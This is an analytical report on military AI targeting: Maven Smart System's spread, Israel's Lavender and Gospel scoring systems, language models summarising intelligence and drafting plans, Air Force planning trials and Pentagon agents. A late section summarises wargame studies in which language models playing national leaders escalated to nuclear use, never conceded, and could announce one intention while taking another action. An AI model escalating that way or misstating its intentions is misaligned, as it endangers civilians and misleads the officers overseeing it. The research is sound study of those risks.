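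Central Command reports that it can identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours as it could before it adopted data-sharing tools from another series of experiments. This self-reported figure also measures volume. American operations in Iran have since shown that a large force can strike at such a pace, but a count of strikes does not measure how many hit the right target.

### Who uses MSS in late 2026

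In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract to extend MSS to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024). A year later MSS had more than 20,000 users. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defence, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). These figures roughly fit Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months. Mazol also said a shortage of secure computing power was one of the department's biggest challenges, because it cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres.

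Many of these users probably never handle a target. MSS now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Marines use it to file routine situation reports, and that about 5,500 of them used the system in one month in summer 2026. Until October, only certain Marine commands had licences, and only on the military's secret network. A new licence covers the whole service, including the reserves, on every network each person may use. The Coast Guard also plans to adopt MSS, according to *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

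NATO uses MSS to track Russian forces, according to 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*, a Ukrainian summary of a July 2026 report in The Times. Poland signed its own contract in November, according to Adamowski's *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (2026), and Udinmwen's *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (2026) puts its value at $300 million. *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* (Siebold, Loeve and colleagues, 2026) reports that defence ministries elsewhere in Europe want to rely less on Palantir and on American technology generally.

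The Pentagon has moved MSS from experimental funding towards a permanent place in its budget. On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defence, ordered that it become a programme of record, a formally approved purchase with its own budget entry. The memo promised "stable funding and resourcing", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Pentagon had already raised the ceiling of its Maven contract with Palantir to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, as Vincent reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026).

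Feinberg also ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to take over MSS within 30 days. Since 2022 that office had paid for the licences and run the text functions, while NGA had produced the image-recognition models. Feinberg wanted MSS to become a programme of record by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year, but the Pentagon does not seem to have announced that it met the deadline.

The office has since changed its name to the Super Intelligence Office because a presidential order requires agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Vincent reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) that in November the Pentagon would not say who directs the MSS programme, and that the office's website no longer lists anyone below its two top officials. This makes it harder for outsiders to find out who is responsible for the system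 just as its use is spreading.

### What the auditors found missing

MSS is central to Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), a larger American project to let all the services and their allies share data and act on it. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for MSS and a related system, the Joint Fires Network. In April 2025, six years after CJADC2 began, GAO found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide investment in the project or track progress towards its goals.

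GAO interviewed officials from all 11 combatant commands. Several commands could not explain how their own projects contributed to the common effort, and at least eight were building or running separate systems for sharing data. The Pentagon's original slogan was to connect every sensor to every shooter, but a senior Air Force official told GAO that this was now widely seen as unrealistic and unhelpful. An October 2024 document defined 12 functions that the new systems should perform. GAO considered this an improvement but said the document still gave no way to measure progress.

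MSS has spread since then, so the commands now share at least one platform, which resolves part of the complaint. Its spread has also made another of GAO's concerns more pressing. Officials from several organisations feared that the Pentagon would come to depend on one contractor's AI software and find it expensive to switch. GAO didn't name the software, but MSS fits the description.

A common platform does not solve the separate problem of a lack of measured goals. The numbers of users and targets measure how widely commands have adopted MSS and how much they do with it. A useful goal would also cover quality, for example the share of nominated targets that later proved to be what the staff thought they were. GAO recommended a framework with clear guidance and a way to track progress. The Pentagon partly agreed, saying that an existing process for managing its investments would provide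 the necessary information as it matured. GAO still listed this recommendation and its two others as open in July 2026.

### British and Chinese counterparts

Britain is building a similar chain. In its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, the government promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. The British Army tested an early version of its part of the web, called Asgard, in Estonia in May 2025.

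Less is known about China. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which commanders use networked data and AI to find weak points in an opponent's forces and strike them. These reports are an American account of Chinese doctrine, and they do not establish which software Chinese headquarters use or how well it works.

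## How Israel's systems score people and buildings as targets

Unlike Maven's recognition models, which mark objects in images, the Israeli systems that have drawn the most attention in Gaza start with records: intercepted calls, contacts, phone locations and old intelligence files. Software uses these to estimate how likely it is that a person belongs to an armed group or that a building serves one, and it can do so without any image of the target.

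Unlike a launcher, a member of an armed group often can't be identified by sight, so the software has to infer membership from habits that members share with many other people. The result is also harder to check, because an analyst can check a lorry's label by looking at the image but has to read the messages and files behind a man's score. Testing is harder too, because nobody outside Hamas has a full list of its members, whereas Liu and colleagues knew which car they had parked in front of their radar.

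### The Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy?

Much of the public evidence comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. For +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), he interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. The Israeli military disputes much of what they said.

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) says it first used the system in operations in 2021. The Gospel combines data from separate collections and suggests structures that are more likely to be linked to an armed group. RUSI, a British defence think tank, says Israel's targeting directorate gathers material including drone footage, intercepted communications and data on people's movements. Out-of-date records are a risk here too, as in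 the earlier example of the depot that had become a clinic.

Lavender proposes people as targets. According to +972 Magazine, it rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

"Where's Daddy?" was one of several programs that followed people already on the list and alerted a targeting officer when one of them reached the family home. The officers said the army attacked people at home because they were easiest to find there. The program did not assess whether anyone was a militant. It relied on earlier links between each person and a phone and between that person and a house, and a mistake in either link could send the bomb to the wrong family.

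One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought this was a serious decision, and said that such decisions did not reach high levels of command.

### From known members to a score

Lavender's developers gave the software data on known members of the two groups. It found characteristics they shared, called features, and searched for them in everyone else. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a machine of this kind without naming Lavender. The book's examples of incriminating features include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

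The formula is secret, but a simple calculation shows how such features could combine. Suppose one adult in 50 is a member, so the odds are 1 to 49. Suppose also that members are ten times as likely as other people to be in a militant's WhatsApp group, three times as likely to change phones often and three times as likely to keep moving house. If the features are independent, the software can multiply the odds by each figure. For someone with all three features, the odds become 90 to 49, a probability of about 65 percent.

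Then a war starts, and nearly everyone flees their home and loses, lends or swaps a phone. Two of the three features no longer distinguish members from anyone else. The true odds for the same person are now 10 to 49, or 17 percent, but the software will still give 65 until somebody retrains it. One of the officers said of Lavender's data that Palestinians change phones all the time in war. A radar classifier trained on open ground and then tested in woodland has a similar problem.

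Unreliable labels cause a different kind of error. A source who had worked with Lavender's data science team said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. Rescue workers might, for example, make many short calls at night to a dispatcher and one another. If the developers label these workers as militants, the software will treat that calling pattern as a sign of membership and raise the score of every ambulance driver who shares it. A few hundred doubtful labels can therefore affect thousands of people who were never in the training data.

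The officers said that Lavender sometimes mistakenly flagged police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people whose phone had once belonged to a militant.

Wrong labels could also spread through contacts. If staff entered a wrongly flagged man in the files as a known militant, everyone in his WhatsApp groups would gain an incriminating feature, and some of them might cross the threshold too. Checking the scores against the same files would not expose the mistake, because the files would also contain it.

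### The threshold and the 37,000 names

In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, introduced as "Colonel Yoav", described a system that rated Palestinians by their similarity to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and set the rating above which a person became a possible target, and that people made the final decisions.

The officers said the army changed the threshold depending on how many targets it wanted. A senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said that superiors constantly pressed for more, and that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days when nobody had a high enough rating. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, most of them as junior members.

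About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that Lavender had identified about 90 percent of them correctly. The army then gave general approval to use the list, the officers said. If the same rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were wrongly marked. If the sample was 300 people, sampling error alone would give a range of about 2,400 to 5,000.

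Lowering the threshold after the sample was taken may distort the error estimate more than chance does. Suppose staff took the sample when the list held 20,000 names, 2,000 of them wrong, and a lower threshold later added 17,000 names, 30 percent of them wrong. The full list would then contain 7,100 mistakes, or 19 percent. The estimate also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. They tested for affiliation with Hamas, which also governed Gaza and employed civilians. If they used the same loose definition as the training data, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result.

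The 10 percent is the share of errors among the people Lavender marked, so its precision is 90 percent. A false-alarm rate is the share of all non-members who are wrongly marked. If 40,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million people were members, the 3,700 wrongly marked people would make up about 0.16 percent of the other 2.26 million. As in the earlier example of the rare launchers, an officer could not judge the list by that low rate, because each name on it would still have a 10 percent chance of being wrong.

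### Twenty seconds and twenty civilians

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target and handled dozens a day. At 20 seconds each, five people could check all 37,000 names in a working week. B. checked only that the person was a man, usually by listening to the voice. The armed wings have no women, so a woman's voice meant the software had probably made a mistake. This check could catch a phone a militant had given to his wife, but not one given to his son or brother. According to B., phones passed to other men caused most of Lavender's mistakes.

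The next step was to estimate how many civilians the strike would kill. One officer said that the army initially allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior member, and another said 15. B. remembered a limit of 15 that fell to five after a week and then rose again. For senior commanders, the army sometimes accepted more than 100 civilian deaths, and one source put the figure at about 300 for the strike that killed Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander.

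These limits were far higher than those in the American campaign against Islamic State. General Peter Gersten, a former deputy commander of that campaign, said in 2021 that the limit was usually zero for a strike on a low-level commander and would have been 30 for one on Osama bin Laden.

The officers' accounts differ on how long this lasted. One, E., said the mass bombing of junior members lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Another, A., said the permissive limits applied for most of his service. If E. is right, much of that bombing took place before the army gave general approval to use Lavender's list, and most of the 37,000 people may never have been attacked. The estimate that Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people therefore cannot be converted into a number of deaths.

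### The military's reply

The military's full response, published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-checking intelligence on members of armed groups. It says the military has no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. The IDF's public explanation, last updated in October 2026, adds that an authorised intelligence officer must approve each target an analyst identifies, and that a commander then decides separately whether to strike. The explanation covers the Gospel and Lavender but not Where's Daddy?

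Both accounts describe tools that combine large amounts of intelligence about people and buildings to save analysts time, and both include a human step between the software's output and a strike. The military had acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace" in November 2023, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. A. also agreed with the military that international law permits attacks on ordinary members of Hamas's armed wing. The accounts differ on what the software produced and how much the people did.

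| Question | The officers' account | The military's account |
|---|---|---|
| What does Lavender produce? | A rating of how likely each person is to be a militant | Cross-checked information, without a prediction |
| Is there a list of people to attack? | Yes, and officers had to treat it almost as an order | No, and an entry alone cannot make someone a target |
| What does the analyst check? | For junior members, often only that the target is a man | The evidence for every target, independently |
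| How does the army limit civilian deaths? | A fixed number for each junior member | A separate assessment for each strike |

Much of the military's reply describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did. Both accounts could be accurate, since an officer under pressure can skip an independent examination that the procedures require. Three officers said that the army used only unguided bombs against junior members, which could also be true even if, as the military says, the clear majority of all its munitions were guided.

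The military's denial that it has any system that predicts who is a terrorist is harder to accept. The best evidence against it comes from the military itself. In his 2023 lecture, a private event that the Israeli media reported at the time, Colonel Yoav described such a system and said it had helped find Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. He did not call it Lavender, so the military could answer that Lavender is something else, but it denied having any system of this kind.

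### New testimony in 2026

In September 2026 Abraham and the filmmaker Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. Over three years they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers (Abraham and Szor, *‘NAZA’*, 2026). According to a review in Time Out (2026), one interviewee designed the Lavender algorithm to detect Hamas members through their phones. This account directly contradicts the military's description of the system.

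The film also adds eavesdropping to the known methods of tracking people to their homes. In *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, Balmer (2026) reports for Reuters that officers described taking data from thousands of hacked phones, and said that the words "daddy's home", picked up by a child's phone, could be enough to trigger an airstrike. The phrase is even weaker evidence than a man's voice. It may establish that a father has come home, but not that he is a militant, so it doesn't correct any errors in the original list.

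The 24 interviews do not independently confirm the 2024 article. Abraham was responsible for both, and some of the testimony in the film had appeared in his earlier reports, so the two groups of witnesses probably overlap. Their accounts also differ in some details. In the film's testimony, the limit of 20 civilians soon disappeared, whereas B. said in 2024 that it fell and then rose again.

Critics question how much the witnesses could have known. Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, argues that they saw only part of the targeting chain, and that intelligence and estimates of civilian deaths informed a commander's decision but did not determine it. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, also doubts that they had first-hand knowledge of the decisions. This objection is strong for an analyst who proposed names and never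 learned what the commander did with them, but weaker for the officer who told +972 Magazine that he had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes, or for B., who knew how long his own checks took.

### Which documents could settle the dispute

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* acknowledges that outsiders cannot establish how much of the reporting is true without full access to the military's systems. It still finds that the evidence suggests the military was more concerned with speed than accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four of the military's digital tools in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

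Several of the disputed points concern things a military would normally record. The report on the 90 percent sample should state how staff chose the names, what threshold they used, and what evidence they accepted as proof of membership. The instructions for labelling the training data would show whether "Hamas operative" included civil defence workers. If Lavender only stores information, its data tables should contain no rating of how likely a person is to be a militant.

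Computer logs could show how long analysts kept each file open and which sources they read. Many 20-second reviews would support B.'s account, while evidence that analysts regularly opened the original intercepts would support the military's. The procedures on the IDF's website don't show how analysts reviewed files in practice or which orders applied in October 2023. To determine whether there was a fixed quota for civilian deaths, investigators would need those orders and the assessment for each strike. Hundreds of assessments with the same limit and no reasoning about the particular target would suggest there was.

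*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Kurz, 2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, discusses an analysis that found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. The legal questions depend partly on whether Lavender is a database that analysts merely consult or a list that they must treat as an order.

### Wrong scores and permissive limits

Civilians die both because people are scored wrongly and because the limits on civilian deaths are permissive, and correcting one problem would not correct the other. A. described a typical case as one Hamas member at home with ten civilians. If the army bombed 100 homes with that many people in them, killed everyone inside and had misidentified 10 percent of the targeted men, it would kill 1,010 civilians, made up of the ten misidentified men and 1,000 members of the households. Bad scores would account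 for only the 110 deaths in the ten wrong homes, and the other 900 civilians would die even if the list were perfect.

A limit of five civilians would have ruled out all 100 strikes if the staff had counted the residents correctly. B. complained that when the limit fell to five, the army could not bomb a house if the whole family was home. Judging by the officers' figures, the rules on civilian deaths probably did more harm than the errors in the list.

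Other deaths came from miscounts and outdated information. +972 Magazine reports that software miscounted the people in a house, and that officers sometimes bombed a house after the target had left because they did not check again. A strike on a house the target had left could kill his family without killing him, even if his score was right and the limit on civilian deaths was strict.

United Nations figures are consistent with the account of attacks on homes. In the first month of the war, 6,120 of the people killed came from 1,340 families. The figures do not show which homes the army bombed because of Lavender.

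Scores and limits also reinforce each other, because a permissive limit can do harm on this scale only if there are enough targets to apply it to. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI supplied those targets. According to the account he cites, the chief of staff told the cabinet two days into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets and that the army did not have 5,000 approved ones. By day 35, the army said it had attacked 15,000, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. Ben Daniel thinks greater accuracy in each strike makes many more strikes acceptable, so it does not bring restraint.

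The daily rate was at least nearly three times that of 2014, but the total does not separate AI-generated targets from others. The same cabinet exchange also weakens Ben Daniel's claim that the killing could not have reached this scale without AI. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly replied that he did not care about targets and told the army to bring down buildings. A government willing to bomb without approved targets might have done enormous damage without software, though the army would have found it harder to present each attack as a lawful strike on a named person.

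### Faces in Gaza, shared maps in Lebanon and Iran

The officers said that by April 2024 the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for attacks on homes, partly because of American pressure. Most of Gaza's people had also fled their homes, and most homes were damaged or destroyed, so software that linked a person to a house no longer worked well.

Israel has also set up large-scale facial recognition in Gaza, according to the Lieber Institute at West Point, the American military academy. Facial recognition links a camera image to a person's record. If that record is wrong, even a correct match can lead soldiers to treat a civilian as a militant.

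Reports on Israel's 2026 operations in Iran and Lebanon mostly describe a different kind of software. Ynet's *Seconds that save lives* quotes Colonel Rotem Bashi, who commands the military's Matzpen unit, as saying that headquarters, pilots, ships and soldiers at the front now all have the same system and data. That system resembles Maven Smart System more than Lavender, and Bashi's account is not evidence that Israel scored the populations of Lebanon or Iran.

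A system like Lavender for either country would need to learn from surveillance data and a list of known members specific to that country. Iran's Revolutionary Guards, for example, wear uniforms and have barracks and a payroll, so the habits that distinguish Hamas members would be little help in identifying them. The 90 percent accuracy figure from the Gaza sample could not be used to judge the accuracy of a target list produced by the new system.

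## Language models that summarise intelligence and propose plans

A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. Developers train it to do this on web pages, books and computer code. The Pentagon has connected such models to Maven Smart System (MSS), so staff can ask questions in ordinary English and request document summaries and draft plans.

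With a language model, an officer no longer needs to know which of the system's many data sources holds the answer to a question. But mistakes become harder to see, because a false sentence can read just as well as a true one, whereas anyone who looks at an image can spot a target box wrongly drawn around a barn.

### What the models do in MSS

Palantir links language models to MSS through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS, which reviewed unpublished Palantir documents, says that Maven Threads analyses documents a user uploads, Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that draw on an organisation's own information, and Maven Logic lets staff build new functions without writing code. A language model also helps staff search the rules on what intelligence they may share with each ally, a check that is notoriously slow.

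Sean Batir, Maven's chief technology officer at NGA until 2025, described more ambitious uses to Katrina Manson. He said a model can help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and develop courses of action, which are plans stating which forces do what, when and with which weapons. It can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the recognition models.

A language model can make false detections more convincing by finding a pattern in them. Suppose a recognition model mislabels a milk tanker as a launcher every morning when it stops at the same three farms. Given a month of these detections, a language model may describe a launcher that moves between three hiding places on a fixed schedule. That regularity can persuade an analyst who would have dismissed a single detection as a mistake.

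An unnamed NGA official says in Manson's book that language models make targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats the claim without saying how long targeting took before, how many targets were involved or what the error rate was. Making the whole process five times as fast means cutting 80 percent of the time, so searching, reading and writing must have taken up at least that much of it. This is plausible for compiling a target folder. But if a drone crew spends half the process watching a house, even instant paperwork would only double the speed.

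### From a question to a cited answer

The details of how MSS answers a question do not seem to be public, but software that answers from an organisation's own records usually searches those records first, then writes an answer using what it finds. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose an officer asks, "Have any launchers moved near the village since Monday, and is anything nearby protected?"

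Before anyone asks a question, the software splits the records into passages and converts each one into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the officer's question in the same way and compares it with every passage:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the list for the question and p is the list for a passage. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. The software then passes the best-scoring passages, perhaps 20, to the language model.

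Omissions begin when the software selects passages for the model. It selects at most 20, so if 30 bear on the question, at least ten are left out, and nothing in the answer shows this. A report that uses the abbreviation TEL, for transporter erector launcher, may score too low to be selected. The software also leaves out records that the officer has no clearance to see.

Outdated records enter at the same step, because the search ranks records by similarity to the question rather than by age. An old entry that lists a building as an ammunition depot may match the question better than a report from last month that mentions in passing that the building is now a clinic. Engineers can make the search favour recent records, but this helps only if somebody recorded the change.

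The model then receives the question and the passages and writes the answer. It can invent things at this step because it favours plausible text, which the passages may not support. For example, one report may place a launcher in the village on Monday, and another may place one by the river on Wednesday. The model may write that the launcher moved to the river, treating two vehicles as one and adding a journey that nobody observed. It may also drop the word "possible" from an analyst's "possible launcher".

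Finally, the software attaches a reference to each statement so that the officer can open the record behind it. An officer who checks the records can catch the invented journey. References don't reveal omissions, because a missing fact has no reference to open. They can also make an outdated record more persuasive, because the record does call the building a depot.

The second half of the officer's question is more dangerous because the answer "There are no protected sites nearby" rests only on a search that found nothing. A site may be missing from the records, as with the no-strike list, or the search may have missed one that is in them. A safer answer would name the lists the software searched and give the date of each.

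### What is known about Claude's part

According to CSIS, Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, powered the language functions of MSS up to spring 2026. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, where Anthropic was the first leading AI company to deploy its models. Press reports say the Pentagon used Claude through MSS in the war with Iran, and through an unspecified Palantir system in the capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future* reports that Anthropic would not comment on its models' use in any specific operation.

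Claude's contribution to any particular strike can only be inferred. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance and produce new lists from damage reports within minutes, but gives no source. Staff were already ranking targets in MSS in 2023, before Claude reached classified networks, so a ranked list from MSS is not evidence that Claude ranked it. Palantir's documents and Batir's account support the narrower conclusion that a language model in MSS can summarise detections and suggest plans.

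CSIS also says the government may use Claude to write some of the code for MSS. A senior Pentagon official praised Claude's coding in March 2026, but neither the government nor its contractors have confirmed this use.

The Pentagon has since ordered its suppliers to remove Claude, after a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to provide models for classified networks, though in the spring CSIS could not tell which of them, if any, would reach MSS. Changing models matters for safety because staff who have learned where one model tends to go wrong may have to learn the weaknesses of the next from scratch.

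### The Air Force's planning trials

The most detailed public figures on machine-written plans come from a series of US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams get about two weeks to build a tool for one part of battle management, and military crews then work through simulated problems. The Air Force has not named the companies or described most of the designs, so some of the tools may not be language models.

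In the first experiment, in 2025, crews fought one scenario with their usual equipment and then a similar one with the new tools, according to ExecutiveGov. In *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, written for the unit that runs the trials, Henley (2025) quotes the officer in charge as saying that the tools could "dramatically reduce decision time". The Air Force claimed that crews worked seven times as fast with the tools and made no more mistakes. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since the crews had just worked through a similar scenario.

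The US Air Force's DASH 2 experiment, in summer 2025, tested software that recommends a weapon for each target. Six industry teams and one military team took part. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people working without it, and was "on par" with them in accuracy. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives a less favourable account from Major General Robert Claude. Staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes and the software wrote ten in about eight seconds, but not all of the software's plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

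Checking then becomes the slow part. If an expert needs two minutes to check a plan, ten plans take 20 minutes, which is longer than the staff needed to write three of their own. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. In one case, according to the Pentagon, a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. At that rate, up to 30 of 300 options would still be invalid.

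In DASH 3, in September 2025, seven teams worked with American, Canadian and British crews on whole courses of action, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting warship. The software took less than a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. The Air Force judged 97 percent of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

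The trials of 2026 were more complex, but the Air Force has released less about their results. In May, an experiment called MASH combined three tools from different companies: one identified objects, another matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and a third wrote the plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes a captain as saying that one tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool it could complete five or six in that time. The analysis was still unfinished. In July, the organisers of another DASH changed the rules of engagement while the crews were working. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that measured every run with and without the companies' tools, but gives none of the measurements.

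| Trial | Task | People alone | With the software | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in 8 seconds | "On par" with people |
| DASH 3, 2025 | Write courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 97% valid (best tool), 48% (people) |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identify, match and plan | 1 tasking in up to an hour | 5 or 6 in the same time | Not released |
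| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and write plans | Not released | Not released | Not released |

### How far the 97 percent carries

In a staged trial, organisers can give people and software the same facts and the same problem, time both, and have experts mark the answers, a comparison that isn't available in war. DASH 3 is good evidence that software can turn a clean set of facts into a workable plan much faster than a crew under pressure.

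The crews were at a disadvantage, however. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken them outside their normal training (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. The crews worked on unfamiliar, unclassified systems and had to remember about 20 pages of briefing. Their score of 48 percent is therefore weak evidence of how experienced planners perform at their usual work.

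The 97 percent is the success rate of the best of several tools, and picking the best tool after seeing the results tends to overstate its true rate. If seven tools each wrote 30 plans and all had a true success rate of 85 percent, luck alone would raise the top score to about 93 percent on average. The winning company had also reworked the briefing's spreadsheets and text so that its software could read them.

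That preparation removed most of the dangers in the officer's question about the village. Twenty pages fit into a language model's input at once, so no search was needed to select records, and the company had already put the data in order. This may be why Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations, or invented information. Human organisers supplied the weather, the source of a subtle error in DASH 2, by announcing events such as a closed airfield.

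The trial also left out the enemy's response to a plan. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out. A more useful test would use records that contradict one another, including a few that are out of date, and measure the quality of the plan the crew finally approves.

### Language models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

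Other researchers have tested whether language models favour escalation, usually by having them play national leaders. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put five models in charge of simulated countries. All five escalated, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive.

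Those models are now old. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have also overtaken. The models played the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

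At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the simulation's random accidents twice escalated a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 to that level. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

The rules explain part of this. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, and a lead of five points won the game. Nuclear attacks weakened both sides' forces, but the victory conditions did not include deaths. The instructions also described one leader as unpredictable and told some players that their opportunity might not come again. The 95 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often a model would recommend nuclear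 weapons to a real staff.

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 won none of its four games against other models and rarely used nuclear weapons. With a deadline, it won six of eight and used them in every game. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, which may account for some of the change, and that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. Even so, a model that appears restrained in one test may not be in another.

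An obvious objection is that a language model in MSS assists staff and does not act as a national leader competing for territory. It drafts options, and an officer can reject them all. As Payne says, nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

The objection is right about the headline figure, but an assistant can still influence a decision through the options it leaves out. If an officer with ten minutes to spare asks for five courses of action and gets five that are all strikes, even the mildest option is a strike. Greipl makes the related point in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that a system's output can affect how officers assess a person under the law even if it never labels anyone a lawful target. Researchers could test for such omissions by giving an assistant the same intelligence with and without a deadline, then counting how many of its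 plans involve waiting or pulling back. The DASH trials already have the crews and scenarios for this test.

### Agents announced and agents in use

An agent is a language model connected to other software so it can run searches, fill in forms and start further steps without a person prompting each one. In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) named seven priority projects, two of them explicitly about agents. Enterprise Agents is for office work, and Agent Network is for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Each project had six months to give a first demonstration.

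The Pentagon announced the launch of Agent Network in June, with Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, as contractors. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds", but says they do not autonomously select or strike targets. That leaves the decision with an officer, but if an agent turns three of forty developments into options, its selection affects what the officer looks at first.

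In the same announcement, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, called the project "warfighting AI at operational scale", but it included no test results, only a promise of future testing and evaluation. A month earlier, Stanley had told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that his office and the American command in Europe were still developing an "agentic" headquarters together. Agent Network has launched, but its performance and the extent of its use remain undisclosed.

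The agents that staff are known to use are mostly office tools. They run on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, which had 1.2 million users and 60,000 agents in May, according to Stanley. By late June the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026) was reporting 1.6 million users and hundreds of thousands of agents. The jump in agents is so large that the two counts may measure different things. Staff can, for example, build agents that draft after-action reports or analyse financial data, according to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*. Later in the year the Pentagon added a version of ChatGPT that handles unclassified documents, according to the U.S. Air Force's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Stanley also says that some agents give real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict, which is closer to targeting than the other uses.

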